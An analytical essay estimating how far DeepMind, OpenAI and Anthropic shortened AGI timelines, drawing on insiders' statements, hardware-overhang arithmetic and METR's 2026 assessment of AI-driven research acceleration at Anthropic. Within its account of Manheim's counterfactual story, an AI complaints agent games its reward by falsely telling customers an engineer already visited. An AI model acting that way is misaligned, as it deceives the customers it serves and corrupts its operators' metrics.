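| 11 months | 11 months | 5.5 months | 2.8 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 36 months | 36 months | 18 months | 9 months |

The six-month end of Greenblatt's range requires only that Cottier's central estimate is right and that slightly more than half of the lead lasts. Three years would require something like Remmelt's "at least a few years" to be right and none of the lead to disappear. Even then, Remmelt's figure covers all of OpenAI, including Radford, Sutskever and Altman, not just its safety-motivated staff.

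A defender of the higher figure could also count the staff's work on GPT-2 and RLHF. GPT-2 helped win Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019, because OpenAI used an enlarged version to persuade a sceptical Bill Gates. RLHF later helped make ChatGPT usable. If GPT-2, GPT-3 and RLHF each removed a separate delay, each would need to have come two months early to produce a total shift of six months, or a year early to produce three years. The scaling laws don't add a fourth delay, since they mainly made GPT-3 look worth building. The three gains would add up only if each project depended on the one before and nobody else caught up in between. A gain of a year from each is possible, but Cottier's evidence suggests that GPT-3 came at most a year early, and Christiano and Schulman both thought that other training methods could have replaced much of what RLHF did for ChatGPT.

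The range can also be expressed as a share of progress. If the whole shift happened in the roughly seven and a half years between OpenAI's founding and July 2023, a shift of six months would mean that 6 per cent of the progress towards AGI in that period would not have been made by then without these employees. A shift of three years would mean 29 per cent. Six per cent is plausible for the people who led the scaling of GPT-3, but 29 per cent is very high for part of one company's staff when Google and DeepMind employed many more researchers.

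Christiano's guess that his own work at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days also suggests a lower total. At four days each, a six-month speedup would take about 45 people like him and a three-year speedup about 270. OpenAI had only about 375 employees at the start of 2023, and most of them had joined after GPT-3. Greenblatt's upper figure of three years therefore requires a few people, Amodei above all, to have sped up AI many times more than Christiano thought he did.

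## What lab insiders and investors say: a small effect, seldom given a number

People who work for or have invested in the safety-motivated labs generally accept that the labs brought AGI somewhat closer. They tend to think the effect was small because others would soon have done much the same, but they rarely put a number on it. Christiano is an exception. He estimated that his own work at OpenAI brought AGI closer by a few days, though he had left the company by then. Nearly all of these people would gain money or standing if the labs did well, which is a good reason to check their arguments closely, though the arguments may still be right.

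### If everyone who worried about AI left

Karnofsky made the argument most fully in July 2025, about six months after joining Anthropic to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. His wife is the company's president, and his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, put the family's stake at tens or possibly hundreds of millions of dollars. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Wiblin asked whether other companies would slow down if Anthropic dropped out of the race. Karnofsky expected AI progress to slow, mostly because Anthropic's people would stop working on capabilities. If everyone in the world who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down".

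In this scenario, Karnofsky thought, the remaining companies would take up most of the investment and many of the researchers. They would welcome the news, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring ambitious people. The main loss would be researchers who work on capabilities because they care about safety. He would like AI to advance more slowly, other things being equal, but thought this way of slowing it would be bad on balance. A defender of safety work at the labs, replying to Remmelt's essay on Anthropic's founders, argued similarly that if worried people avoid capabilities research, the main effect is that the remaining researchers care less about the risks, and the slowdown is secondary.

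"Slight" could mean weeks or months, and the rule that connects Christiano's figures (share of research input × duration × elasticity) gives a rough estimate. If a tenth of all capabilities researchers left and nobody replaced them, an elasticity of 0.5 would mean that research ran about 5 per cent slower. AGI would then arrive about three months late if it was otherwise five years away, or about five weeks late if it was two years away. Karnofsky gave none of these numbers, and the calculation treats researchers as interchangeable. The early history of GPT-3 suggests that a few researchers matter far more than the rest, so the delay could be several times longer if they were among those who left.

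Karnofsky's estimate also depends on what rivals want. He "emphatically" rejected many critics' view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, because he thought too many of the people building AI either do not believe in the risks or do not mind them. In a prisoner's dilemma, every company would prefer to go slowly but hurries because the others do, so a company that withdrew would take some pressure off the rest. When Wiblin suggested that some leaders might be more worried in private than they admit, Karnofsky replied that he knew a fair amount about what the big players say in different settings and would be very surprised if Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or China's AI developers secretly wished to slow down.

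Karnofsky may well be right about those people, but removing a competitor can delay a rival's product even if the rival has no wish to slow down. OpenAI wanted to release a chatbot in any case, but seems to have released it months early because of a rumour about Anthropic. Karnofsky's stronger argument is that by 2025 there were enough other competitors to keep up the pressure.

### Leaving in 2025 and never having started

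An estimate of what would happen if people left the labs in 2025 is weak evidence about what would have happened if they had never founded them. By 2025 the methods were public, investors had seen ChatGPT, and many companies knew how to train large models. Even if everyone who had ever worked at Anthropic stopped on the same day, that would not undo any speedup they had already caused.

Wiblin noted that around 2019 the only serious contenders were OpenAI and DeepMind, whose leaders were then much more worried about AGI than many later entrants. Karnofsky agreed that the effect would have been larger in the past. If people who thought like him had stayed away ten years earlier, he thought there would have been "a much bigger slowdown", though still a moderate one. He said much the same about "10 or 20 years ago".

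The starting date matters because ten years before the interview, in July 2015, DeepMind already belonged to Google and OpenAI was five months from opening. A boycott starting then would have removed the safety-minded founders of OpenAI and Anthropic but left DeepMind's first five years unchanged. Only a boycott beginning before 2010 could have prevented all three labs, so that is the one to compare with estimates for the whole movement. "Moderate" could mean either one year or four, but it is hard to reconcile with a shift of several decades.

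Karnofsky gave two reasons for thinking the slowdown would have been moderate at most. He suspected that some people who said they cared about safety did not really think as he did, so they would have carried on. He also thought that safety-minded people were often the first to notice what AI could do, but that others were not necessarily far behind. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published its GPT-3 results, another developer would have needed about six months to match the model. That fits Karnofsky's second reason fairly well, but it fits less well with how Dario Amodei remembers the period.

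In early 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise that AI would keep improving with more computing power and data. He said he could not overemphasise how unlikely this had seemed in 2019 and 2020, and that many people inside and outside OpenAI did not accept it. He also said that until recently only three to five companies, all American, could build frontier models. Even if there were five, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind, made up most of them. If the idea was that unpopular and so few companies could compete, then without the three labs it might have taken a good deal longer than six months for someone to act on it.

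Amodei gave a slightly different account on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. He thought the number of people who understood scaling had risen a lot between 2014 and 2017, which makes an independent discovery more likely. But he named DeepMind's Legg as perhaps the first person who really knew it, and DeepMind is one of the three labs missing from this alternative history.

### Investors who expected to be replaced

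Tallinn invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic. In the discussion of Remmelt's essay, he wrote that people often ask why he invests in AI if it worries him. He thought these critics usually imply, wrongly, that without his investments AI would not happen, or at least "not nearly as fast". He gave no number for how much slower it would have been.

Tallinn's main reason was that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most of the alternative histories he could imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start. When a critic suggested that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without him and Moskovitz, Tallinn was certain that it would not, and thought it might even have sold its shares at a higher price.

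Later events support him, though not conclusively. Adept, which a former OpenAI vice-president helped to found, raised $65 million in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. That was about half as much as Anthropic's first round of $124 million, but investors were evidently willing to back former OpenAI leaders before the boom. Replacing all of Anthropic's round a year earlier would probably have been possible too, even if it took a few more months. Sutskever's new company raised $1 billion in 2024, but this is a weaker comparison because every investor had heard of ChatGPT by then.

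Tallinn was less sure about recruitment. He found it plausible that Anthropic attracted some of its first employees by pointing to investors who shared their concerns. Greenblatt similarly thought the endorsement in Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI could matter more than the money. Tallinn had worried that investing would signal approval, and discussed this with Yudkowsky beforehand.

He also thought that Anthropic's founders had preferred investors like him because they did not want profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, his money may have slowed AI development slightly. A company that answered to ordinary venture capitalists might have released Claude as soon as it worked, instead of holding it back for safety research. This is speculative, but the same money from other investors would not necessarily have produced the same company.

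Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He reasoned that he can give away more when he is richer, and that safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly. For example, a $10 million investment might grow to $1 billion if AGI is close but to only $20 million if it is far off, so he would have more to give when the need was most urgent. The policy makes sense if his investment has almost no effect on how soon AGI arrives. If it brings AGI closer, it adds to the danger his gifts are meant to reduce, and the gifts have to make up for that. He accepted that it was uncertain whether the safety work he had funded compensated for the companies' advances.

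Tallinn conceded that the criticism was fair if you choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons as you do, as some decision theorists recommend. One safety-minded investor may be easy to replace, but the effect is larger if all of them refuse, along with the engineers and founders who think alike. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, doubted that people's decisions are linked closely enough for the theory to apply. He had declined mainly to avoid signalling approval, contributing to the risk or becoming biased in the company's favour.

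Karnofsky used a similar argument about linked decisions to defend Anthropic, since its withdrawal would not lead reckless rivals to withdraw. That argument is relevant to whether Anthropic should stop now. The historical question is about the people who founded, funded and staffed the three labs, many of whom did reason alike, believing that AGI was coming anyway and that careful people should build it. Each of them could have been nearly replaceable while together they brought AGI much closer.

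### A cost that Carlsmith thinks Anthropic repays

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help write the principles that guide Claude's behaviour. He put the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, counted shorter timelines among the company's real harms, along with its contribution to racing and risky development. He judged that the good a frontier company can do, by publishing safety research or supporting sensible regulation, currently outweighs these harms. He was less sure of this than he would have liked, and he did not estimate how much the company shortens timelines.

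A judgement of this kind limits how large the shift can be, but only for someone who knows how much an extra year before AGI would reduce the risk. Suppose each extra year lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, and Anthropic's good influence lowers it by half a point. The company then does more good than harm if it has brought AGI forward by less than six months. If an extra year lowers the chance by two points, the limit is three months. Carlsmith gave neither figure, but he thought a delay of at least a few years to improve safety would probably benefit even people who cared only about themselves. Someone who values delay that highly and still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm must believe either that it has brought AGI forward by much less than a few years or that its good influence is very large.

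In his footnotes, he conceded that Anthropic's researchers "played a meaningful role in accelerating capabilities in the past", citing Amodei's work on the early GPT models. He also complained that parts of the AI safety community have been too fastidious about the possibility that safety work speeds up capabilities, though he saw arguments on both sides.

The concession concerns work that Amodei did at OpenAI, before Anthropic existed. GPT-3 would exist even if Anthropic had never been founded, so Anthropic didn't cause this acceleration. Carlsmith can consistently believe that the company is good for the world and that its founders had already sped up AI a great deal. But his favourable verdict on Anthropic has little bearing on the combined effect of the three labs, because it leaves out the only specific example of acceleration he gave.

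Carlsmith also tested his judgement by imagining the AI industry without Anthropic, and felt worse about that world. He cautioned that such thought experiments might mislead, because the result depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI, for example, AI progress worldwide might have been hardly any slower.

### What the heads of the labs admit

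On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked Amodei whether Anthropic was drawing people into AI who would otherwise have gone into physics or finance. The company had about 150 employees at the time, and Amodei thought 30 or 40 were physicists. He answered that many of them would have come anyway, because machine learning was already fashionable, as finance had been twenty years earlier. But he said that some would not have, and that Anthropic was also "causing GPUs to exist", meaning that its orders led to the manufacture of more AI chips. He regarded such effects as among the downsides of building frontier models.

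Forty physicists are a small addition to a field of many thousands, but a head count may understate the effect, because Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish were also physicists and did much of the work that persuaded the industry to build larger models. Amodei thought AI was already improving so fast that even another invention on the scale of the transformer would probably not speed it up much. If he is right, ideas from any one lab after about 2023 had little effect on the date of AGI. The argument is much weaker for 2019, when most of the industry was not yet trying to scale up.

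Amodei came closest to giving a number when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed its first version of Claude by "roughly six months". He said the company did this partly because it was unsure about safety and partly because it did not want to "kick off a race". He evidently believed that one product could start a race, an assumption that also underlies Habryka's high estimate for ChatGPT.

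Anthropic held Claude back for six months, but this delayed the wider boom by less than that. Claude came out in March 2023, so without the delay it would have come out in about September 2022, roughly eleven weeks before ChatGPT. If it had caused the same excitement, the boom would have started eleven weeks sooner, but people might not have noticed a chatbot from a company they had never heard of. Even an eleven-week delay is shorter than the fifteen weeks by which the rumour about Claude may have brought forward ChatGPT's release.

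Demis Hassabis regrets the pace more openly. He told Axios (*DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI*, 2024) that he would have preferred AI to stay at "more of a scientific level", but that it had become too popular. In a later Guardian interview, *Demis Hassabis on our AI future*, he said that if he'd had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" and done more projects like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. These remarks count against Karnofsky's picture of rivals who have no wish to slow down, at least for one important rival.

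Hassabis has reasons to prefer this version of events. He works for Google, which ChatGPT embarrassed, and he won a Nobel prize for AlphaFold. He was also talking about products. If research had continued, keeping AI in the lab for longer would have delayed AGI much less than it delayed chatbots. But without the commercial boom, labs would have had far less money for chips, so AGI would probably have come somewhat later in the history he prefers.

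DeepMind helped create the competition that Hassabis regrets. In an interview with Fortune, he discussed how the company's sale to Google inspired Musk, Altman and others to join forces. By 2026, according to McDowell, he was describing "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worrying about a race to the bottom. He has not said how much later AGI would come if he had never founded DeepMind.

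Hassabis estimated that about 90 per cent of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry came from DeepMind, Google Brain or Google Research, but this doesn't show how much safety-motivated labs shortened the time to AGI. The figure combines DeepMind with two teams that were not created because of worries about AGI, and whose breakthroughs include the transformer. It also doesn't account for how soon others would have made the same discoveries. A group could be first to nine discoveries out of ten and bring each forward by only a few months.

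The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports Hassabis's view that the field is "pretty much on track" to meet Legg's 2010 prediction that AGI would take about twenty years. Legg made that prediction in the year he helped to found DeepMind, and could hardly have left his own plans out of it. So even if the prediction proves accurate, it doesn't show that the labs had no effect, because we still don't know when AGI would have arrived without DeepMind.

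Altman has at times defended short timelines, writing in February 2023 that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. Someone who holds that view has little reason to play down how much OpenAI sped up AGI. But Altman did not estimate the amount, and in his best-known remark on who had accelerated AGI, he credited Yudkowsky.

### Shares, salaries and friends

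Karnofsky called the concern about his family's stake in Anthropic "totally legitimate" when Wiblin raised it. He said that he had never cared much about money and that the company's success would hardly change how he lived, but he did not expect anyone to believe him. He advised listeners to consider what a speaker knows and what might distort their view, including money, ideology and personal history. The same advice applies to critics, some of whom have spent years arguing that the labs should not exist.

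A reader told Carlsmith that someone who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real but planned to accept shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family. He said he might give them up later. An Anthropic employee in the same discussion thought that shares affected their own judgement very little compared with friends, colleagues and a secure, respected job. Another reader replied that people are not always aware of what influences them. Both may be right, in which case refusing shares would remove only part of the bias.

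Financial interests could bias an estimate of the timeline shift in either direction. A company looks better to worried critics if someone else would have built the same thing a few months later, but investors prefer a company that nobody else can match. In a leaked presentation, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models might soon be too far ahead to catch. A lab can sincerely hold both views if a lead of a few months is worth billions of dollars but makes little difference to the date of AGI.

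Outsiders can test some of the insiders' arguments for themselves. They can check Tallinn's claim about replaceable money against what similar start-ups raised, and Karnofsky's claim about fast followers against how long other labs took to match GPT-3. Karnofsky's claim about what rival leaders want is much harder to check, because it rests partly on private conversations.

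## A world without the labs: a later start and a faster finish

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, described in some detail how others might have done the work of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic if those labs had never existed. In his essay *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* (Effective Altruism Forum, 5 October 2025), AI development starts later but then moves so fast that the world gains hardly any time.

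Manheim conceded that "none of this is evidence". He wrote the story to counter what he considered an equally fictitious assumption, that without the labs humanity would have had more time to make AI safe.

### The quiet timeline

In Manheim's story, researchers still discover that neural networks work well on graphics chips, but companies take years longer to buy the chips and refit their data centres. Transformers still come out of work on machine translation, and they catch on because they run easily on many chips at once. Nobody talks about general intelligence or making the models larger and larger. Cloud companies sell the first big language models, which are a little better than GPT-2, as a dull text service. During the pandemic, purchasing departments find that these models can negotiate prices.

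The public notices language models in a "productivity spring" in 2025, about two and a half years after the real launch of ChatGPT. Hobbyists find that much larger models trained on stolen text work much better, but they can't afford to go further. Google, Microsoft and some Chinese companies quietly copy them and pay for it out of profits. They soon train models as big as GPT-4 for several million dollars each, instead of a hundred million or more. By the start of 2027 they are spending billions on models that run on 2027 chips and using systems of "GPT-6 level" internally. By then the world has "mostly caught up" with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI takes over its own development during that year.

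Manheim was writing before GPT-6 existed and probably just meant a model two generations beyond GPT-4. Read literally, the reference to GPT-6 would put the world without the labs only a few months behind ours, since OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 2026.

The story's account of safety is much gloomier. Companies treat dangerous behaviour as a fault that costs money, and fix each case as it arises. In one episode, a telephone company's AI agent is rewarded for closing complaints quickly, and learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. The company apologises, and the industry responds to such incidents by adding monitoring dashboards. Safety starts to look urgent only when people are already handing control of their infrastructure to AI. Manheim concludes that without the labs, the world would have gained little or no extra time and lost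 much of the safety work.

The second half of that conclusion follows largely from what he removed. In his story, Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis or Altman, and neither Hinton nor the computer scientist Stuart Russell worries about AI. A world without the labs could still have had worried scientists and a movement writing about the danger, and it would have used any extra years quite differently. The first half, about time, doesn't depend on who is worried and can be checked with arithmetic.

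### How much of the delay a late starter recovers

Suppose that without the labs, companies start scaling up their models N years later, but then take c years less to reach AGI because they have better hardware. Then

timeline shift = N − c.

The reason to expect a positive c is a hardware overhang, which is computing power that exists but that nobody yet uses for large AI models. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by the research group AI Impacts, describes two extremes for what happens after a pause in training larger models. Progress might resume at its old rate, in which case c is zero and the whole delay remains. Or developers might jump straight to where they would have been without the pause, in which case c equals N and no delay remains. The post places the truth somewhere in between but doesn't estimate where.

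Recent trends allow a rough guess. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Most of the remaining growth comes from bigger budgets, since training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year.

A company that starts N years late with the same budget can therefore buy 1.49^N times as much computing power. The early starters would have needed some years of ordinary fivefold growth to reach the same amount, and those are the years that the late starter saves:

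c = N × ln 1.49 / ln 5 ≈ 0.25 N.

So better chips make up about a quarter of the delay, if budgets in the late world start as small and grow as fast as in the actual one. The table shows the result for several delays, alongside two claims that are more optimistic about catching up.

| Case | Delay N (years) | Recovered c (years) | Shift (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim's story as he tells it | 2.5 | over 2 | under 0.5 |
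| The same delay, better chips only | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Five-year delay, better chips only | 5 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Ten-year delay, better chips only | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten-year delay that shrinks to under four | 10 | over 6 | under 4 |

The last row represents the LessWrong commenter's claim that even a ten-year head start would have brought AGI less than four years closer. Computing power that grows fivefold each year increases by a factor of about 15,600 in six years. Ten years of better chips supply a factor of 54, so the late world would need another factor of 290 from elsewhere, most obviously from higher spending. If the first serious training run in our history cost $5 million, its equivalent in the late world would have to cost nearly $1.5 billion.

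Google or Microsoft could afford a $1.5 billion training run, but it would be a strange first experiment. As AI Impacts points out, a huge training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A cautious company would work up to $1.5 billion through a series of smaller runs. If that took eighteen months, c and the shift would both be about five years. The commenter's figure is therefore somewhat optimistic but not absurd, as long as rich companies would have raised their budgets very quickly after seeing the first results.

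A later start also makes a complete recovery less likely because it delays the money, recruits and user data that AI products bring in, and the AI tools that speed up research.

The answer also depends on how far away AGI is, because budgets can't grow 3.5-fold every year forever. If the first run costs $5 million and nobody can ever spend more than $100 billion, budgets reach that ceiling in about eight years. After that, computing power grows only as chips improve. A late starter that has also reached the ceiling can buy the same chips, so it has caught up completely. For example, suppose scaling starts in 2020 in our world and in 2030 in the world without the labs. If AGI needs so much computing power that our world would only get there in 2040, both worlds get there in 2040. If our world gets there in 2027, while budgets are still growing, the other world gets there about seven and a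 half years later, counting only the advantage of better chips.

Someone who expected AGI in the 2040s could therefore reasonably think the labs had hardly changed the date. The same reasoning supports a much larger shift if AGI arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues now expect.

### Whether the chips would have been there

All of this assumes that chips improve at the same rate whether or not anybody is building large models. One forum commenter thought that hardware determines nearly everything, and argued that somebody would still have invented the telephone if you had assassinated everyone who ever worked on it but left batteries, amplifiers and wire on sale.

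But AI companies paid for much of the recent hardware. When a defender of the labs argued that models developed later would advance faster on better chips, Remmelt replied that the race after ChatGPT had itself increased investment in chip design and production. He admitted that he didn't know how to model the effect. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* similarly objects to the idea that chips would keep improving during a pause. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, so less AI should mean slower progress in both.

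Chip prices provide a partial test. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which sold widely in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did in 2016. Between the P100 and the H100 at its early 2023 price, performance per dollar improved by roughly 45 per cent a year. Since then it has improved by about 49 per cent a year across all AI chips sold, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. Over the same period, quarterly spending on AI chips rose sixteenfold, from less than $4 billion to about $60 billion. The rate of improvement showed little visible change as spending grew, which favours Manheim's view.

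There are three reasons not to rely on this too heavily. The prices include Nvidia's large profit margin, so the chips may have improved faster than the value for money that buyers got. Engineers take years to design a chip, so much of what the new money paid for may not have been on sale by 2025. And AI was already an important market before 2023, partly because of DeepMind and OpenAI.

Slower chip progress would have a limited effect on the shift, because better chips recover only part of the delay. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, gives a rate of about 35 per cent a year for performance without regard to price. If value for money improved at that rate, c would be 1.9 years for a ten-year delay. At 20 per cent a year it would be 1.1 years, and at 66 per cent it would be 3.1. Better chips alone would recover six of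 the ten years only if they improved by more than 160 per cent every year.

The boom probably mattered more for the number of chips than for their quality. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year since. Without that surge, a company that suddenly wanted $60 billion worth of chips in one quarter would be ordering from an industry that normally sold $4 billion worth. It would also need data centres to house them, and one that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build. The overhang in that world would therefore be smaller than the price of a single chip suggests.

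Manheim's story avoids the shortage through luck. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In the story, pressure from European regulators and supply problems during the pandemic lead it to license its technology to Intel, Nvidia and others, so chip production can expand quickly when demand arrives. The absence of three AI labs does not seem to make this much more likely. The story's copy of GPT-4 also costs only a few million dollars to train, but four years of chip progress at 49 per cent a year would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $20 million. Better training methods could make up the difference, but in the story few people have been working on them.

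History offers little evidence that a delayed technology fully catches up. AI Impacts looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology's progress while its inputs kept improving, and the technology then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped record-breaking in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years, but progress stopped again before they quite reached the old trend.

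A reader suggested the American navy as an example. It built few large ships under the interwar treaties, then many aircraft carriers during the Second World War, when aircraft had become much better. The researcher who had done the search found the data on fleet sizes too unreliable to use. The war would also have led to a shipbuilding boom without any treaty. The same reader pointed out that an overhang doesn't imply a full recovery, since a technology can grow faster after a pause and still end up behind where it would have been without one.

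These precedents are only loosely relevant to a world without the labs. Most concern a ban or a war, and one of AI Impacts' explanations for the lack of catch-up is that bans tend to last and scare away investors. Manheim's scenario has no ban, but its companies also don't know that progress could have been faster, so they have no earlier trend to return to and less reason to hurry.

### Earlier AGI or a slower takeoff

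Some people are glad that language models came early, and not only because they think the shift was small. The defender of the labs who argued with Remmelt accepted that early language models bring AGI closer, but thought they also make takeoff slower. Takeoff speed usually means how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The defender seems to have included the approach to human ability too, because the benefit they described was more time to work with systems that are nearly AGI. A comment elsewhere on the forum describes the ideal case, in which researchers work out how to build AGI well before they have enough computing power to do it, so they can experiment on weaker versions.

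Takeoff in the narrower sense may also be slower if AGI arrives when computing power is scarce. Another commenter guessed that OpenAI used about 10,000 graphics chips to train GPT-4 but needed only about eight to run it. At that ratio, the chips that trained it could run more than a thousand copies at once. If a late AGI had plenty of chips, many copies could immediately start work on improving it. Someone else asked whether an AGI built in 1999 that could run only on one or two supercomputers would be safer than one built in 2029 that could run on billions of machines. They thought it depended on how long engineers took to adapt the early one to ordinary computers, because a gap of decades would allow fairly safe experiments but a gap of a few months would not help.

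The disagreement about the approach to AGI is easier to quantify. Another participant in that discussion compared two hypothetical futures. In the first, humanity has ten years to work on safety but has the kind of system that will become AGI for only the last two. In the second, it has six years, with such systems available throughout. If a year with the right kind of system is worth w years without one, the first future is worth 8 + 2w and the second 6w, so the two are equal when w is 2 and the second is better when w is higher.

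The catch-up model gives a general version of this. An early start gives up N years of waiting and adds c years with the relevant systems, so it helps safety only if

w > N / c.

With better chips alone, N/c is about 4, so w has to exceed about 4, meaning that a year spent studying real language models would have to be worth more than four years of work before they existed. If a ten-year delay would shrink to four, w has to exceed only about 1.7, and in Manheim's story it barely has to exceed 1. People who believe in a large overhang therefore have two reasons to forgive the labs. They think the labs shortened the time to AGI only a little, and that experience with real systems made up for much of the lost time. Both reasons are weaker if the overhang is small.

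For people who do practical safety work, w could well be above 4, because methods for controlling language models are hard to test before such models exist. AI Impacts also considers time near the end more valuable, because models are then more powerful and people have a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. In Manheim's world, the years of waiting are worth almost nothing because nobody works on safety during them.

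People who consider alignment a theoretical problem, largely independent of any particular kind of AI, put w much closer to 1. They want as many years as possible before AGI, and they have little reason to give up several of them for more time to study language models. The defender agreed that a slower timeline would be better if these people were right, but thought they were very wrong, and couldn't imagine a recipe for alignment that doesn't depend on the type of AI.

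Another objection, from a discussion of proposals to pause AI, is that overhang arguments give a second-order effect more weight than the first-order one. A delay gives people more time, and faster progress afterwards offsets some of the gain. Anyone who thinks the delay is harmful overall has to show that the harm from faster progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time that is left.

Remmelt's point about chips also weakens the case for an early start. The labs gave people more years with weak language models, but they also helped to set off a boom that made computing power plentiful much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. An AGI built in the next year or two would have far more hardware to run on than one built in the ideal case, where researchers know what to build but have to wait for the chips.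 The defender agreed that the boom had advanced AI hardware, but thought that earlier language models still meant a slower takeoff. That may be true, but the boom would still narrow the difference in takeoff speed between the two worlds.

Remmelt rejected the trade for a different reason. He thought no method, practical or theoretical, could keep a fully autonomous AGI safe over the long term. On that view, extra years with its predecessors can't make it safe, so he would count any shift towards an earlier AGI as a loss.

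## Measured acceleration inside Anthropic in 2026

Most estimates of how much the labs sped up AI come from people who could not see inside them. In autumn 2026 METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, got a much closer look at Anthropic than outsiders usually get at an AI lab. On 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, those with clear goals and checkable answers, about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the current speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

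A doubling of speed at Anthropic does not convert directly into months off the time to AGI, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past. Estimating a timeline shift requires comparing the actual world with one that has no Anthropic, and that difference depends largely on what other companies are doing.

### What METR saw and measured

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The scores covered both released and unreleased models, though METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased ones, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's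 models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

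When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. It also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum, and that it is unclear how well the scores reflect broader abilities.

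*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted the graph and found that it is also consistent with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A steeper slope increases a company's lead every month, whereas a jump increases it only once, so the two interpretations imply different leads a year from now.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had to leave out key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore dispute the benchmark scores, as dprkay did, but they can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion. METR said much of the redacted evidence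 had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have resolved the dispute.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers told METR of "signs of life", according to Bot Mutiny.

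If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If better algorithms normally supply between half and two-thirds of the improvement, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

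Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that their labour and the computing power for experiments are about equally important, so that

pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same computing power for experiments, doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour. Cotra's final guess is that doubling overall progress takes about ten times the labour. That implies an elasticity of about 0.3, close to the 0.35 that fits Christiano's figures for ChatGPT, although his figures concerned money rather than researchers' time.

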